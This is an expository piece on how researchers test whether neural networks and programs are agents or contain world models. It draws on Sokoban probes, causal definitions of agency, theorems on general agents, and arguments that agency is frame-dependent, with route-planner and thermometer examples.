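The experiment does not settle the matter, because the test concerns the moves that the network outputs and the probes show only its plan. To complete the test, an experimenter would have to change the layout of a level that has no player and see whether the network then chose different moves. In some of these levels, the network lost its plan after many steps, which the researchers could not explain.

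The test also requires that the system can learn that its output has no effect. The picture showed that the player was missing, but the network had never trained on such levels. Training on them might not help, because its rewards there would be the same whatever it did. Those levels would neither encourage nor discourage planning, so the planning it learned on other levels would probably persist.

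### Does the network contain a model?

So far we have assumed that the network has some model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose criteria for checking this. They consider a world *W*, an observation function *α* that turns the state of the world into the network's input, and the part *f* of the network that turns the input into internal numbers. The network contains a world model if a simple function *g* recovers a simplified description of the world, *φ*(*W*), from those numbers:

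*g*(*f*(*α*(*W*))) = *φ*(*W*).

A linear probe is one example of *g*. The description *φ* must also be simple, or at least understandable to people. Almost any network would meet this condition for some description, so Li and colleagues add three more conditions.

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the same description directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output, because otherwise the task itself would have forced the network to represent it.
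- It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output that varies.

The positions of the boxes fail the first of these conditions because they are already in the picture. The planned pushes meet the conditions much better, since probes could not recover them well from a square or its neighbourhood in the picture, a single move does not reveal the whole plan, and editing the plan changes how the network plays. But it is debatable whether a plan describes the world. Which way a box will go depends on the network's own choices, so the probes are partly predicting the network's behaviour rather than the game.

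More importantly, Li and colleagues' criteria cover only the state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, but the causal definition is about those effects. The best evidence that the network represents them comes from the kernels. Extending a "right" mark one square to the right encodes where a push leaves a box, and the negative numbers at walls encode that some pushes are impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a transition model, a model of how each action changes the state. They could not explain 21 of the 96 channels or how the network decides when to switch between boxes, so the rest of the transition model may be missing or just undiscovered.

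### Must a capable agent have a model?

A different approach is to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model, whatever its design. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue many goals. The proof assumes a fully observable environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent follows a deterministic policy and is given goals of up to *n* subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

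Let *P* be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The theorem states that anyone who can query the agent's policy can estimate *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal the probabilities. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.75 when goals have two steps, a bound that is almost uninformative. With 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.075. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, even a perfect policy need not reveal anything useful about these probabilities.

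*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot observe everything, and does not require them to be as general.

Richens and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the Sokoban network. Sokoban is finite, fully visible and has fixed rules, as the theorem requires, but a box in a corner can never leave it, so many states cannot be reached from others. The network also pursues only one kind of goal and cannot be given a new one. If all the conditions were met, the network's world model would have to be exact, because every move in Sokoban has only one possible result and the theorem's bound on the model's error is zero when the transition probability *P* is 0 or 1.

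The theorem also varies the agent's goals, whereas the causal definition concerns changes in the consequences of its actions. An agent that succeeds at many goals in an environment with fixed rules might fail completely if those rules changed. An earlier theorem is closer to the causal definition. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, proves that agents that continue to do well under a wide range of changes to their environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Adapting well to changed consequences therefore requires a model, at least under that theorem's conditions.

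A system can have a model without using it to choose anything. Li and colleagues describe a network with two sets of internal numbers, one containing a model of the world and the other determining the output. A probe would find the model, but editing it would not change the output. Even a model that affects the output may serve no goal. A program that predicted where every box in a Sokoban level would go, given the player's moves, would need a complete model of the game. If the rules changed and someone retrained it, its predictions would change only to match the new rules, not to bring about any particular result.

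## Whether the verdict depends on who chooses the variables

A new wall on a Sokoban board can be described as an input to the network or as a change in the consequences of its moves, and whether the network counts as an agent depends on which description we choose. The same problem arose with the route planner's map and the weights of the rocks. It comes from the causal test itself, which can't be run until someone has sorted the system into rules, mechanisms and outcomes.

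### Carey's objection

The second part of Ryan Carey's objection, in the comments under Kenton and colleagues' forum post, was that besides deciding what counts as a policy, we need to know which of the policy's causes count as representations of the action's influence on the world.

He speaks of representations because an action cannot be caused by its own effects. When a mouse sets off to the right, it has not yet found the cheese there, so its policy must be shaped by something earlier that represents that outcome, such as a memory of yesterday's cheese. Someone must then decide which earlier causes count as representations. Carey doubted that such questions have objective answers. He thought the paper's clear definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

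Whether the variables describe the world or the system's representation of it matters little for a mouse, whose memory updates when the cheese moves. But an internal search represents the world with a file or a set of learned numbers, which someone can change without changing the world. Deleting a bridge from a planner's map counts as a change in consequences only if the map counts as a representation of what the route will lead to. The code is the same either way, so reading it doesn't show whether the map counts as one.

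The wording of a definition can hide this choice. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires that when "the outcome model" changes, an agent adapts in a way that maintains or improves its performance toward an objective. If someone wrongly marks a bridge as slow in the planner's map, the planner switches to the ring road, which shortens the predicted journey but lengthens the real one. Whether the planner has met the requirement depends on whether the model and the objective concern the map or the actual roads.

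### What carries over between rounds

Tom Everitt's reply to Carey relied on the slot-machine derivation in Appendix B of Kenton and colleagues' paper. The derivation starts with a diagram of two rounds, leaves out the first round's choice and reward, and merges the remaining variables from the two rounds. No arrow in the two-round diagram runs backwards in time, so an action never has to cause itself. In the merged diagram, observing the policy means observing the second round's policy, while setting it means setting the policy in both rounds.

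Neither Everitt nor the paper applies this to a planner, but we can try it on one that keeps its map between runs. The driver can take a 20-minute bridge or a 30-minute ring road. Her planner has no traffic feed, but after each trip it stores her travel time for the road she used. If roadworks slow the bridge to 60 minutes, the planner prints "bridge" on the first morning, stores 60, and prints "ring road" from then on. Without the roadworks, it prints "bridge" every morning.

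The modeller chooses the printed route, the driven route and the arrival time as variables. Only the map carries the program's results from the first morning to the second, so it belongs to the second morning's rule. Leaving the first morning out of the model then produces an arrow from the real travel times to that rule. This is useful because it gives a reason to treat the map as part of the rule and not as an input.

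The arrow does not make the planner an agent. Suppose the driver takes the ring road every morning whatever the planner prints, and a new lane cuts the travel time on that road from 30 minutes to 15. The planner stores the new time and switches from "bridge" to "ring road", even though its output affects nothing. It therefore fails the disconnection test, as the planner with a live feed did.

The derivation also began with a decision to count one morning as one round. Other choices give other results for the same program.

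| One round is | What happens to the map within a round | Does the rule respond to the real roads? |
|---|---|---|
| one candidate route that the search scores | it stays the same | no, only to the stored times |
| one morning | it changes only at the end | yes |
| one year, starting from the factory map | it changes many times | no, the rule is always "store the latest times and print the quicker route" |

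*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt co-supervised, turns the appendix's idea into a general theory and offers a way to choose between treating a learned rule as a mechanism and as an object-level variable. The rule counts as a mechanism only if it settles. If it keeps changing, the modeller should treat it as an object-level variable. Ånestrand reasons that something whose behaviour never settles cannot be described as pursuing one goal over time, so a person who constantly changes their mind would be better modelled as part of the environment.

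Oddly, this makes the verdict on a planner depend on how often travel times change. Suppose a live feed updates the map every morning, and the bridge takes 20 minutes one day and 60 the next. The map never settles, so it counts as an object-level variable, and the rule "print the quicker route" never changes. In a town where travel times rarely change, the same map settles and becomes part of the rule, so the program counts as responding to the roads there but not in the busy town.

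Ånestrand raises a similar puzzle about human memory. As someone accumulates memories, their policy may be changing, or it may be a fixed policy that already included what to do with any memory they might acquire. In a system with two learners, even the number of agents can depend on whether the modeller treats one learner's rule as a mechanism. Ånestrand concludes that finding all the possible agents requires considering every way of dividing the system.

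The construction helps least with a planner that plans a single journey from a map made by surveyors, because that planner has no earlier rounds. A modeller could include the surveyors' measurements in the graph and then remove them, which would again produce an arrow from the roads to the rule. But that arrow would look exactly like one that came from the planner's own experience.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Everitt wrote that he mainly valued the work for clarifying concepts such as influence and incentives, and that whether practical algorithms exist was almost irrelevant. This answers Carey's complaint that we still have no full procedure for identifying agents, but not his doubt about right and wrong answers, which concerns the concept as much as the procedure.

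### Three models of a thermometer

Kenton and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that the labels "decision", "utility" and "chance" have meaning only relative to the variables in the model. If a modeller leaves out a utility but keeps its causes, the algorithm labels those causes as utilities. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels the variables that the decision affects as decisions.

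Their Appendix C illustrates this with a designer's blueprint, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. The first two models don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between them. When the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is how a builder turns a blueprint into an instrument. Changing the temperature scale changes the blueprint, but not how the builder reads it. When the model leaves out the blueprint, the mechanism is which thermometers get made, and that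 changes with the scale.

Each model contains an agent and describes the designer's work sensibly. A modeller who kept only the thermometer would find no agent, since an arrow between mechanisms needs two variables. Zachary Kenton said in the forum comments that he expected the presence of agency to survive coarse-graining, but this example shows that it cannot survive every coarse-graining. The paper is more cautious and allows that the level of detail may affect whether a modeller finds any agents.

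### The argument that agency is frame-dependent

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the central claim that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference used to judge it. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that judging each of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. Jonathan Richens co-wrote both this paper and *Discovering Agents*.

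- Someone has to draw the boundary. A person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a program that learns with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers.
- Someone has to decide where an action originates. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down is hardly the source of its fall, whereas a bird is the source of its wingbeats. For a general method the paper turns to Kenton and colleagues, whose answer depends on the choice of causal variables.
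- Someone has to say which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
- Someone has to say which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which looks adaptive, but it always gives the same output for the same input, which does not.

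A *reference frame* is a set of these four commitments. Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that any judgement about a system's agency is relative to a frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

The paper also calls the commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that someone has to make them. The replies that follow are worked out from the argument itself. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, but anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Having two frames for agency would be no more of a problem if we had a rule for converting between them. The paper offers no such rule, although causal abstraction provides one for some pairs of models, such as the two models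 of the actor and critic.

Interventions also rule out many of the goals that the paper presents as troubling. A reward that is always zero fits any behaviour, but Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good rules, so an agent with that reward would never change its rule. A mouse that turns round when the cheese moves therefore cannot have that reward. The broken thermostat never changes its rule either, so by this test it has no goal. A defender of the paper could fairly answer that the fixed order of preference is an additional assumption.

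The causal test distinguishes an agent from its environment, but the two are interchangeable under at least one other definition. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from the history of signals to the next action, and an environment as a function from that history to the next observation. Swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, so a route planner could be the environment and a road network the agent. Suppose a bridge takes 20 minutes to cross, plus one minute for every 50 cars. Under the causal test, the planner differs from the road network because a planner with a live feed changes its rule when that formula changes, whereas the formula stays the same whatever rule the planner follows.

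The point about adaptation is harder to answer. Under the causal definition, only a change in the rule counts as adaptation. But the paper is right that the definition leaves the modeller to decide where the rule ends and its input begins, which is the question Carey raised.

### Harmless and damaging relativity

Some dependence on a frame is harmless. A route planner with a live feed is an agent in relation to the predicted travel time but not in relation to the driver's arrival time. Both statements are true, just as a dog can be large for a terrier and small for a wolfhound. The question of whether the planner is an agent has to specify the quantity in relation to which it is being judged. Once it does, modellers who disagree about the answer disagree about a fact.

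The question can also specify the system's boundary. The planner alone fails the disconnection test and the planner together with its company passes, but these are different systems. The question can specify the length of a round as well. A planner that stores each day's travel time adapts from one morning to the next, and over a year it follows one unchanging procedure for adapting. We can report both facts without choosing between them. The thermometer's changing labels are also harmless if each modeller says which choice and which result they mean.

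The live-feed planner, whose verdict changed when a modeller left out the driven route, is a different case. Both modellers had the same program, printed route and arrival time in mind, yet one of them could conclude that the planner passed. Adding "relative to a model without the driver" to the verdict doesn't help, because the phrase doesn't describe the planner or the roads. It only reflects an ambiguity in the instruction "make the arrival time independent of the printed route". A developer could get the verdict they wanted by choosing what to leave out of the model.

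### Constraints on the choice

Kenton and colleagues give modellers rules for choosing variables. The variables should represent things the modeller cares about, and it should be fully clear how to measure and set each one, including its mechanism. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping. For the route planner, "bridge" and "ring road" would not be enough if the program could also print "no route found". The variables should also be logically independent. A model shouldn't contain both the two travel times and the minutes that the bridge saves, because nobody can set the saving to zero while the times stay at 20 and 30.

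The rule about measuring and setting limits the choice of variables most, but it also limits which systems we can test. An engineer can set an entry in a planner's map. An engineer can also change any number in the hidden state of a network like MuZero, but may not know which change would mean that stalemate now wins. Until researchers find that out, the mechanism is not a legitimate variable, even though the search depends on it.

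A second constraint is that the verdict should not change when we add more detail to the model. The disconnection test cuts the path from the output to the outcome, so the variables on that path are the most useful to add. Adding the driven route to a model of the live-feed planner can overturn a pass, so we should reject the pass. Adding the phone's screen between the planner and the driver changes nothing further, because the planner still responds to traffic when the screen is broken.

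But a description of every transistor in the planner's computer would contain no rule that ever changes, because the same electrical laws hold throughout and the map is a pattern of charges, an object-level state like any other. The test would find no arrows between mechanisms and therefore no agent, as it would with a description of a mouse's atoms. Ånestrand compares a diagram of a system's moment-to-moment dynamics to Dennett's *physical stance*, which explains a thing by its physical makeup, and the diagram derived from it to the intentional stance. A verdict can be stable only across descriptions that treat the same things as rules, so this constraint narrows the choice Carey identified but does not remove it.

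Abel and colleagues instead suggest turning Dennett's intentional stance into a principle for selecting frames by their predictive or explanatory power. They leave the details open, but the live-feed planner shows how a comparison might work. One model treats the planner as an agent that wants the driver to arrive early, and the other treats it as a program that minimises the travel time in its map. If the planner prints "bridge" whenever two routes tie, the models predict the following.

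| Condition | "Wants an early arrival" | "Minimises the time in the map" | What it prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 20, ring road 30 | bridge | bridge | bridge |
| Bridge slows to 60 | ring road | ring road | ring road |
| Bridge 20, but the driver takes the road it did not print | ring road | bridge | bridge |
| Bridge 60, but the driver always takes the ring road | bridge | ring road | ring road |

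The models' predictions differ only when the driver stops following the advice, and the second model is right both times. We can therefore use predictions to choose between frames, but only under conditions that someone has thought to include. The first model is enough for a driver who always follows the planner's advice, but city officials who want to know what the planner will do once people start ignoring it need the second.
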